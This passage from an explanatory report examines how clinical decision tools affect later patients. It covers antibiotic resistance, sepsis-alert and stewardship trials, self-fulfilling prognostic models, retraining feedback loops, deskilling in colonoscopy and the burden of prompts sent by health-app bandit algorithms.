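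E also depends on the drug. A broad-spectrum antibiotic kills more kinds of bacteria than a narrow-spectrum one, so it favours resistance in more of them. Doctors rely on some drugs when others fail, and losing one of those to resistance would do more harm.

E also depends on where the patient is, because resistant bacteria spread more easily on a crowded ward with shared bathrooms than among people at home. One more course of a drug may do little further damage where most bacteria already resist it, but could do more where resistance is still rare. For some contagious infections, such as gonorrhoea, E may be negative, because curing one person protects others. A single national value of E would therefore be too high for some prescriptions and too low for others.

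### The SCREEN trial

Trials of alerts seldom measure infections that the extra treatment might cause, but SCREEN, the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, did. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., *JAMA*, 2025) reports the trial's results, and Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive-care trials, describes them in detail.

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert that goes off when a patient has two of three signs within 12 hours: low blood pressure (100 or below), fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute) and reduced alertness. The nurse then gets a message to notify a doctor, and the doctor gets one to record whether the patient's condition fits sepsis. The doctor decides on treatment, but the researchers also trained staff in the importance of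 treating sepsis quickly.

The trial took place in five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. For the first two months, the alert ran silently on all 45 wards, recording which patients met the criteria without notifying anyone. The researchers then switched it on for five wards at a time, in random order and usually every two months, until every ward had it. They analysed 60,055 patients, 29,442 on wards with active alerts and 30,613 on wards with silent ones.

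| Outcome | Active alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) | Implied change per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) | −5 |
| New dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) | +7 |
| Code-blue call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) | +1 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) | +1 |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) | −2 |

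The ratio for deaths is a relative risk and the others are odds ratios. The last column applies each ratio to the rate on wards with silent alerts. A code-blue call summons the emergency team, usually for a cardiac arrest. HealthManagement's *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that more calls may not mean more arrests. Staff may have called the team sooner, though this would explain the dialysis figures less easily.

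### Why were the unadjusted death rates equal?

After adjustment, deaths were 15 per cent lower with the alert, but before adjustment almost the same share of patients died in both groups. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* points out this gap and notes that the difference became significant only after adjustment.

The pandemic could explain it. Because the researchers switched the alert on gradually, the great majority of patients on wards with active alerts arrived after COVID-19 had begun to spread. On those wards, 11.8 per cent of patients had COVID-19 on admission and 22.7 per cent had weakened immune systems, compared with 5.2 and 15.8 per cent on wards with silent alerts.

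Suppose that without an alert, 12 per cent of patients with COVID-19 and 2.6 per cent of other patients would die (both rates are invented). Given the actual share of COVID-19 patients in each group, 3.1 per cent of the silent-alert group would die, and 3.7 per cent of the active-alert group would die without the alert. If the alert prevented 15 per cent of the deaths in the active-alert group, that group's rate would fall to about 3.2 per cent. The trial observed rates of 3.1 and 3.2 per cent, so a sicker active-alert group could have hidden a real benefit.

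The researchers planned the adjustment before seeing the results. In *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial of Electronic Early Notification of sepsis*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) predicted that wards set aside for COVID-19 would be over-represented in the active-alert group and committed to adjusting for them. But other things also changed during those 22 months. For example, doctors learned to treat COVID-19 better, so later patients might have survived more often even without the alert. The reliability of the adjusted result depends on how well the model accounts for such changes.

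The size of the benefit is also a reason for doubt. By the trial's estimate, the alert prevented one death for every 206 patients, or about 143 deaths in the active-alert group. The researchers planned the trial assuming that the alert would help only patients who triggered it, and 4,299 in this group did. If so, it prevented 33 deaths per 1,000 of these patients. In the year before the trial, only 82 of every 1,000 such patients died, although the pandemic probably raised that figure.

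The recorded changes in care were small by comparison. In the 12 hours after an alert, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 76 more patients per 1,000 than on the wards with silent alerts, and 39 more per 1,000 had a lactate test. These changes seem unlikely to have prevented 33 deaths. Nurses and doctors may also have watched these patients more closely, which the records would not show.

HealthManagement adds that deaths fell among patients both with and without a documented infection. This could be a real effect, since an alert based on blood pressure and breathing could help anyone who is deteriorating. But the same pattern would appear if the adjustment had not removed all the differences between the groups.

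### Did the alert cause more infections?

Arabi and co-authors had named *C. difficile* and resistant bacteria as safety outcomes before the trial ended. They had reason to expect harm, because their protocol cited an earlier study that had linked a sepsis alert to more antibiotic use and more *C. difficile*.

In SCREEN, the link between alerts and antibiotic use is unclear. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8 per cent on wards with active alerts started a new antibiotic during their stay, compared with 72.2 per cent on wards with silent alerts. But a smaller share of patients triggered an alert on the active wards (14.6 against 17.6 per cent). Patients who both triggered an alert and started an antibiotic therefore made up 11.8 per cent of all patients on active wards and 12.7 per cent on silent ones. After adjustment, patients on active wards also spent slightly more days without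 antibiotics.

The trial therefore does not show that the alert increased antibiotic use overall, so the rise in *C. difficile* has no clear cause. Doctors may have switched to different antibiotics or tested more patients for the infection, or the adjustment may not have fully accounted for the sicker patients. The fall in resistant bacteria is equally hard to interpret. Both confidence intervals come close to 1, so chance could explain much of either result. The rise in dialysis is much less likely to be due to chance, and it relies on the same adjustment as the fall in deaths, so trusting the adjustment for deaths is a reason to take the rise in dialysis seriously too.

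SCREEN randomised wards, so its infection counts include patients who never triggered an alert. These patients made up more than 85 per cent of those on active wards. The counts would include a *C. difficile* infection that a treated patient passed to a neighbour, but would miss any infection that appeared after discharge. If bacteria spread from an active ward to a silent one, they would raise the silent ward's count and make the alert look safer than it was.

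Calculating E requires dividing the number of additional infections in other people by the number of additional antibiotic courses. SCREEN identifies neither number, so even a clear rise in infections would not give a value for E. It does not distinguish infections that patients developed because of their own antibiotics from infections they caught from someone else.

### Prompts that recommend a narrower drug

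Some systems account for resistance directly. The INSPIRE trials tested one in hospitals run by HCA Healthcare, a large US company. *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial* states that up to 40 per cent of hospital patients receive unnecessary or needlessly broad antibiotics, and cites reducing future resistance as a reason to use narrower drugs.

*Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs when a doctor orders an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient outside intensive care. It uses more than 60 variables, including past antibiotics, earlier test results and how often the hospital finds resistant bacteria, to estimate the chance that the infection involves a resistant organism that would require the drug. If the chance is below 10 per cent, a prompt recommends a standard drug. The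 doctor can override the prompt for any reason.

The 10 per cent limit implies a value judgement, much as a limit on side effects did for vasopressors. Let r be the chance that the standard drug will not work, L the loss to the patient from starting with the wrong drug, and K the additional harm of the broader drug to the patient and to everyone else. The broader drug is worth using when

rL > K, or r > K/L

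With a limit of 10 per cent, K is a tenth of L, so the rule gives one ineffective first choice the same weight as ten unnecessary courses of the broader drug.

Doctors had been using the broader drugs far more freely. Before the prompts, 55 to 73 per cent of patients with cancer received at least one, depending on the infection. But among those with pneumonia or an abdominal infection whom the software classed as low-risk, fewer than 1.4 per cent had MRSA, the resistant bacterium doctors usually treat with vancomycin. A doctor who knowingly gave vancomycin at that level of risk would be judging an ineffective first antibiotic to be at least 70 times as bad as an unnecessary course of vancomycin. Most doctors had no such estimate of the risk, and fear for a patient with weak immunity would make them more likely to choose the broader drug.

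The four trials randomised 59 hospitals for pneumonia and urinary tract infections, and 92 for skin and abdominal infections. Hospitals received either the prompts, with education and feedback for doctors, or routine efforts to improve prescribing. Across all patients, the prompts substantially reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics. The 2026 analysis looked at the 36,861 patients with cancer, about 6 per cent of the total.

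| Infection (patients with cancer) | Reduction in days of extended-spectrum drugs | Cultures with a resistant organism |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 27% | 5% |
| Urinary tract | 24% | 16% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 17% | 15% |
| Abdomen | 24% | 5% |

The first column compares the change at hospitals with prompts to the change at the other hospitals over the first three days of each stay. The trials cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of the education and feedback.

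Transfers to intensive care, readmissions and deaths were similar in the two groups, but the analysis could have missed a modest harm. Among cancer patients with pneumonia, the death rate fell from 8.8 to 7.6 per cent with the prompts and from 8.6 to 6.8 per cent without them. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between these changes, treating patients as independent, runs from about 1.6 points in favour of the prompts to 2.7 points against. The evidence is also limited for patients with very low white blood cell counts, who made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cancer patients.

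The trials counted days of extended-spectrum drugs as a proxy for resistance in other patients, which they did not measure. The proxy is sensible because resistance might take years to appear and would spread to hospitals in both groups. But counting days of use cannot show how much resistance the prompts prevented, or whether 10 per cent is the right limit.

A fixed limit may also add to resistance over time, because the risk estimate includes the hospital's own rate of resistant bacteria. If that rate rises, more patients pass 10 per cent, and the software stops recommending standard drugs for them. Doctors then use more of the broader drugs, which favours still more resistance. The broader drugs are right for each of these patients, who need a drug that works, but a hospital that follows the rule should check whether the share of patients above the limit is growing.

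### Choosing a drug for urinary infections

*A Decision Algorithm to Promote Outpatient Antimicrobial Stewardship for Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection* (Kanjilal et al., 2020) addresses the same trade-off for a common infection outside hospital wards. The program it describes uses a patient's records to predict whether the bacteria will resist each of four antibiotics. It recommends one of two first-line drugs unless it predicts that neither will work, in which case it recommends one of two broader, second-line drugs.

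In past cases from two Boston hospitals, the program would have chosen second-line drugs 67 per cent less often than the doctors did, and drugs that the bacteria resisted 18 per cent less often. Both rates could fall because the doctors had given second-line drugs to some patients who didn't need them and first-line drugs to some whose bacteria resisted them. Once a program has corrected those errors, any further cut in second-line drugs means more failed treatments, and the designer again has to decide how many are acceptable.

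This test on past records is more convincing than most because a laboratory can test one urine sample against several antibiotics. The researchers could therefore look up whether a drug the doctor had not chosen worked against the bacteria, whereas the records of a patient with sepsis never show what a different dose would have done. However, a drug that works in the laboratory may not cure the patient, and no doctor was using the program's advice. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Antibiotic Prescribing* also includes a system fitted to a children's hospital in Cambodia. Local fitting is important because a drug that works for most patients in Boston may fail elsewhere.

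### An AI consultation tool in Kenya

A general advice tool may do little to reduce overprescribing if it was not designed to. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, enter their notes as usual. A language model reads the notes and offers advice on diagnosis and treatment. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 patients, most of whom had an infection or fever.

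The tool had no clear effect on how often treatment failed within 14 days, which was the main outcome, or on antibiotic prescribing. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76 per cent and officers without it to 79 per cent. Experts judged the decision to prescribe or withhold antibiotics correct for only 42 per cent of these patients in the first group and 46 per cent in the second. This comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too strong for such advice to change.

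Spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with the tool, by an average of 15 US cents per patient after adjustment (interval 4 to 25 cents), which was more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the language model. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and they note that the savings could come from cheaper drugs as well as fewer prescriptions. Cheaper drugs would help the clinics and their patients but might not reduce resistance, because an antibiotic's price is a poor guide to its effect on bacteria.

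The trial could not have detected a change in resistance. It followed patients for only two weeks, and officers in both groups worked at the same clinics. If one group's prescriptions had favoured resistant bacteria, those bacteria could have spread to the other group's patients.

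## Effects on later patients: altered outcomes, records and skills

A decision system can harm later patients even when nothing physical, such as resistant bacteria, passes between patients. When doctors act on its output, they change the patient's outcome, and the hospital records the changed outcome. Doctors and software developers then use those records to decide how to treat later patients. Doctors may also get worse at a task once software does part of it for them.

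### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

An outcome prediction model estimates a patient's chance of survival or recovery. Doctors often respond to a poor forecast by giving more treatment, such as prescribing a cholesterol drug to someone at high risk of a heart attack. When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may give less. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to help avoid overtreating patients whose outlook is so poor that doctors expect treatment to be futile.

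*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still discriminate well, meaning that it has a high area under the curve (AUC). The AUC here is the chance that a survivor had a better forecast than a patient who died, with ties counting as half.

In this invented example, a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients. A model correctly predicts 80 per cent survival in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. Doctors decide that the second group has too little to gain and stop treating it.

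| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first group | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors in the second group | 40 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Area under the curve | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Before the model is used, there are 120 survivors and 80 deaths, or 9,600 possible pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model ranks 4,800 pairs (80 × 60) correctly because the survivor is in the first group and the patient who died is in the second. In another 4,000 pairs, both patients are in the same group, so they tie and count as half. The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or 0.71. Afterwards, there are 20 more deaths and the AUC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 0.80. The model appears to have improved because doctors have widened the gap in survival between the groups.

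Another common check, calibration, would reveal the change. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. Here only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed no one's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect. But hospitals often respond to poor calibration by updating the model. The updated model would predict 20 per cent survival for the second group, which matches the new records and gives doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

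The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which doctors treated everyone or no one before the model was introduced. The model splits patients by a single yes-or-no feature, doctors then treat only those whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps both groups, reserving it for those with the better outlook can never lower the AUC, however accurate the model was on past data. This policy causes harm when doctors used to treat everyone. Simulations also produced harmful cases in which treatment helped one group and hurt the other. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, and the treatment effects did not have to be extreme.

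The example also works in reverse. Suppose that no one gets the treatment at first, so 80 and 20 patients survive, and the model leads doctors to treat the second group. Its survivors rise to 40, and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.71. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its falling score would lose 20 lives. The meaning of a change in the AUC therefore depends on what doctors did before and how they use the forecast:

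| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises, the model | If the AUC falls, the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Did harm | Did good |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Did good | Did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Did good | Did harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Did harm | Did good |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this may help explain results such as the Epic Sepsis Model's poor score at Michigan. That explanation would hold only if staff had prevented sepsis in many of the patients the model flagged. The table is also hard to apply to most hospitals because they already treat some patients with a condition and not others.

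### Who loses when a forecast comes true?

The first people harmed are the 20 patients in the second group who die for lack of treatment. Patients with a poor outlook can still benefit from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest survival, but their tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would help most.

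The externality falls on the next patient with the same features, because the records now show that four in five such patients die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this effect could last for years. In its example, a hypothetical model recommends against ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that limit, so they no longer receive it. If the technology then improves enough to save them, the hospital cannot find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on such patients.

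Later patients can be harmed even if the first patient was not. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even if it changes only how an outcome comes about. For example, doctors may respond to a prediction of death by withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. The record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so doctors cannot learn from it whether treatment would have worked.

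A test on past data misses all of this because the data come from patients treated the old way. In the example, every past patient in the second group received treatment, so the records can show that 40 per cent survive with it but not how many would survive without it.

Routine monitoring may miss it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the FDA and the EMA, its European counterpart for medicines, mostly covers checks of predictive performance, and they recommend also tracking changes in treatment and outcomes. They think the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians. They also favour models that estimate a patient's outcome with and without treatment, although these need either large trials or records that include every important reason for a doctor's choice of treatment.

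No one knows how often such harm occurs, since the proof and simulations used no patient data. In The Independent's *AI could lead to patient harm, researchers suggest*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said in 2025 that the National Health Service did not yet use these models widely. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery, described how the harm could start. A hospital buys a tool to find the knee-replacement patients who need intensive rehabilitation. Places are limited, so the hospital gives them to the patients with the best forecasts, and the others recover more slowly, as the tool predicted.

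### Records that a successful model has changed

The opposite problem occurs when a model predicts a bad outcome, doctors treat the patient in response, and the treatment works. The patient is recorded as flagged but surviving, so the prediction looks like a false alarm.

Suppose that 100 patients a year reach intensive care with a certain pattern of test results, and that 50 of them would die under usual care. A model estimates their risk of death at 50 per cent, which is above its alert threshold of 40 per cent, and the extra care that follows saves 20 of them. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, which show only 30 deaths, its estimate for the same pattern falls to 30 per cent and the alert stops. Without the extra care, 50 of the next year's 100 patients die. Developers usually combine several years of records, so the estimate would fall more slowly.

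Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. For the first two scenarios below, they set the models to catch 90 per cent of cases and measured how much specificity fell.

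| Scenario | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9–39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | 8–15% of specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. If specificity fell from 80 to 60 per cent (invented figures), false alarms would double, and so would the time they take from other patients.

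The second scenario is the hardest for a hospital to notice because one project causes the harm and another suffers it. Clinicians who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed. A team that later builds a mortality model finds many patients in the records who had early signs of kidney trouble and survived, so its model underestimates how dangerous those signs are. The team may not know that the hospital was using a kidney model. In the third scenario, treatment prompted by one model makes the other model's prediction out of date. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* notes that new predictions would need freshly gathered data, which can be costly or impractical.

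These losses depend on assumptions about how well treatment works and how often clinicians follow the model. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. A model should distort the records most where it is most useful. The kidney-injury alerts in the earlier trials barely changed patients' outcomes, so they would have done little to distort the records.

Later patients with the same warning signs are harmed because the retrained model no longer flags them. A test before the first launch cannot detect this harm, because the model has not yet influenced any outcomes in the data. A test after retraining can miss it too if the hospital sets aside part of the new records for testing. Patients who were saved after the model flagged them appear as false alarms in those records, as they do in the training data, so a model that does not flag such patients will score well.

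### Can a hospital keep its records usable?

A hospital could avoid the problem by never retraining the model, but the model would then become less accurate as patients and treatments changed. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. According to ACP Internist, they recommend simulating each model's updating plan at each site before using it, and tracking when predictions influence care. A useful log would record whether a clinician saw the prediction and what they did next.

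With such a log, developers could separate patients whom the model affected from those it did not. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving affected outcomes less weight in training, and acknowledges that this leaves the model with less to learn from. The lost data are also the most useful, because a model influences care mainly for patients at high risk. Unless doctors act on every alert, flagged patients whom they chose not to treat could fill part of the gap. But doctors usually had a reason not to treat these patients, such as signs of recovery that are missing from the record.

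The most reliable remedy is to withhold alerts from a randomly chosen group of patients. The system still calculates their scores, but nobody sees them, so these patients' outcomes show what happens without the model. The ethical problem is that some of them may die for lack of an alert. In the invented example, an alert saves one flagged patient in five. Measuring the death rate without alerts to within about 10 percentage points takes about 100 flagged patients, and 20 of them would die whom an alert would have saved.

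For one hospital with 100 such patients a year, this would mean switching the alert off for a year, which is the harm the hospital was trying to avoid. But the number of untouched patients needed does not grow with the total number of patients. A group of 50 similar hospitals, with 5,000 such patients a year, could leave the same number untouched. This would lead to 20 more deaths, but it would avoid an error that would cause 1,000 deaths a year.

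An untouched group is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the alert works, because its members may be giving up nothing. At that stage, it is the control group of an ordinary trial. Once a trial has shown that the alert saves lives, the hospital would be withholding a known benefit from some patients to help later ones, and should not do so without independent ethical review. It could reduce the harm by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. Their outcomes would help it decide where to set the threshold, but it would learn little about the patients at highest risk.

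### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Software can also affect later patients through the doctor. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

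Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI software after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the software.

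| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software marked polyps.

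If using the software weakens doctors' unaided work, trials may have overstated its benefit. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. But if the doctors used it for some patients and not for others, their unaided work might already have suffered. In Poland, the software seems to add 2.9 points when compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but nothing when compared with the months before it arrived.

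### Reasons to doubt the Polish result

The drop also has explanations unrelated to skill. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors find fewer adenomas, and the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the colonoscope. However, the extra patients filled time that screening had used, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study.

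The change in patients is a stronger objection. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but more of the later patients were men, which should have raised the rate. The adjustment accounts for these differences only roughly, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the centres had randomly assigned all the later patients to unaided examinations. The low detection rate with the software fits either explanation, because fewer patients with adenomas would lower both later rates.

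The drop was also uneven. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which might have been unusually high that autumn by chance. It was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 men, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. This pattern fits a local change at one or two centres at least as well as a general loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

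In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when software reliably handles detection, doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Three of the researchers behind the study replied that their work was hypothesis-generating.

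### A later study in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than adenomas.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
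|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did clearly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, however, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last periods, so the software may have slowed their improvement even though their rate did not fall.

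The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors return to working unaided. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss there too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. Neither study could separate the software's effect from changes over time, but a trial that randomised the order of the periods with and without the software could.

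### The patient on a day without software

If the loss is real, it harms patients examined when the software is off or broken, or at a clinic that never bought it. No program has made a recommendation about these patients, so nobody would count a missed adenoma among the software's harms.

Tests on past data miss the loss because they measure how many polyps the software finds in examinations recorded before doctors began using it. A randomised trial can also miss it if the same doctors examine both groups, just as the kidney-alert trial could not detect distraction that affected both groups.

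A hospital can still include the loss in its decision. Let g be the software's gain in detection over doctors who have never used it, d the loss in unaided examinations, and u the share of examinations that remain unaided. Overall detection improves if

(1 − u)g > ud, or u < g / (g + d)

Suppose the gain is 8.1 points, as in the pooled trials, and the loss is 6.0 points, the full Polish drop. The software then raises overall detection as long as fewer than 57 per cent of examinations are unaided. But if the unaided doctors in those trials had already lost 6.0 points, the true gain is only 2.1 points and the limit falls to 26 per cent. A hospital that uses the software in nearly every room would improve its overall detection in either case, but one that shares a machine between two rooms, leaving half of its examinations unaided, would reduce it in the second case.

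Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure detection with and without the software separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Measuring unaided detection before the software arrives would give a hospital its own baseline. If the software helps, patients examined during practice go without that help to maintain the doctor's skills for others. Practice on simulated examinations would avoid withholding it from real patients.

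## Personalised health messages: burden and experimentation

Some phone apps decide several times a day whether to prompt a person to walk, brush their teeth or take medicine, and learn from the response. Unlike a programme with a limited number of phone calls, an app doesn't have to choose between people, because it can message everyone at almost no cost to its operator. But frequent prompts can wear out a user's patience. A prompt that works today can make next week's easier to ignore, so the patient harmed later by a decision may be the same person who received the first prompt. The app also has to test prompts on people to learn which ones work, and much of the benefit from that testing can go to others.

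### How a bandit algorithm chooses

A bandit algorithm is a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses actions based on their immediate reward and sometimes tries an uncertain action to learn about it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to choose between the one that has paid best so far and one they have hardly tried.

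Many health apps use Thompson sampling, which sends a prompt with a probability equal to the chance that the prompt is better than sending nothing. Suppose the algorithm estimates that a prompt sent now would add 2 minutes of walking, with a standard error of 4 minutes. The true effect then has about a 69 per cent chance of being above zero, so the app sends the prompt with that probability. With more data, the standard error shrinks and the probability moves towards 0 or 1.

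Designers like bandit algorithms because they can learn from little data. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planned a toothbrushing study with only 140 decisions per person, which they judged too few to learn how each prompt changes the person's later behaviour. A standard bandit avoids this problem by treating each decision as separate, so it ignores any effect of today's prompt on tomorrow's response.

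### A month of prompts

In this invented example, a user who has had no recent prompts walks 10 extra minutes after a prompt. Each prompt reduces the effect of the next by a tenth, and each day without a prompt undoes one of these reductions.

| Schedule over 30 days | Prompts | Effect of the last prompt (minutes) | Total extra walking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 30 | 0.5 | 96 |
| Two days on, one day off | 20 | 3.5 | 124 |
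| Every second day | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Every third day | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A policy that maximises each day's response sends a prompt every day, because even the thirtieth prompt adds half a minute of walking that day. This produces about a third less total walking than sending half as many prompts. A bandit that optimises only same-day walking would not improve with more data, because its estimate of the immediate effect is already correct.

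Users can also leave. Laroche, Safsafi and colleagues (2021), in *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities*, study a service whose advertisements earn money but drive users away. If no rewarding option keeps the users the service already has, and future rewards count almost as much as present ones, the best plan is to stay with the option that has the highest value of

r / (1 − g)

where r is the average reward per user per day and g is the number of users the next day for each user today. Suppose that daily prompts add 10 minutes of walking per user, but 5 per cent of the remaining users delete the app each day. The total is 10/0.05, or 200 minutes for each person who started. If prompts every second day add an average of 5 minutes a day and only 2 per cent of users leave, the total is 5/0.02, or 250 minutes. A bandit would still choose daily prompts, because 10 is more than 5.

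A bad policy can look better when users quit. Suppose half of 100 users gain 10 minutes a day from prompts and the other half gain 2. If the users who gain 2 minutes delete the app and stop sending data, the average gain per remaining user rises from 6 minutes to 10, while the total gain falls from 600 minutes to 500. An evaluation should therefore include everyone who started.

### How HeartSteps counts recent prompts

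HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks at up to five times a day. In its first study, 37 inactive adults used it for 42 days, and at each possible time the software had a fixed 30 per cent chance of sending a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports strong evidence that the suggestions had less effect on walking the longer people had been in the study.

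For the second version, a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure, they gave the algorithm a running measure of recent suggestions called the "dosage". If X is the dosage at one decision time, the next value is

X′ = 0.95X + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion in the meantime

X′ = 0.95X if it has not

Dosage, which measures the burden of the app's messages, approaches 20 for someone who receives a suggestion at every opportunity. Once the suggestions stop, it halves in a little under three days. Dosage also counts the app's separate messages to people who have been sitting for a long time, because those add to the burden.

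Every night, the algorithm estimates, for each level of dosage, how much future reward a person would lose by receiving another suggestion. The next day, the app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that its immediate benefit exceeds this loss. In the earlier example of a 2-minute benefit with a standard error of 4, a future loss of 3 minutes would reduce the probability from 69 to 40 per cent.

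The estimate of future loss is based on the strong simplifying assumption that a suggestion affects later rewards only through the dosage, and that the person's other circumstances vary independently of what the app does. This keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce, but it would miss disengagement caused by something other than dosage, such as a badly timed suggestion.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated users based on the 37 people in the first study. It earned more reward than a standard bandit for 29 of them. The reward was the logarithm of steps taken in the half-hour after each decision, and the average gain was about 30 over 450 decisions. If the logarithms are natural, that is roughly 7 per cent more steps in a typical half-hour. The two methods also differed in how they handled changes in people's usual activity, so the comparison does not show how much of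 the gain came from the dosage.

In a pilot with eight people, seven walked more in the half-hours after decision times than they had in the week before they installed the app. The average rise was 125 steps. The pilot had no comparison group, and people may walk more for a while with any new app. The extra steps could also have replaced walks people would have taken later.

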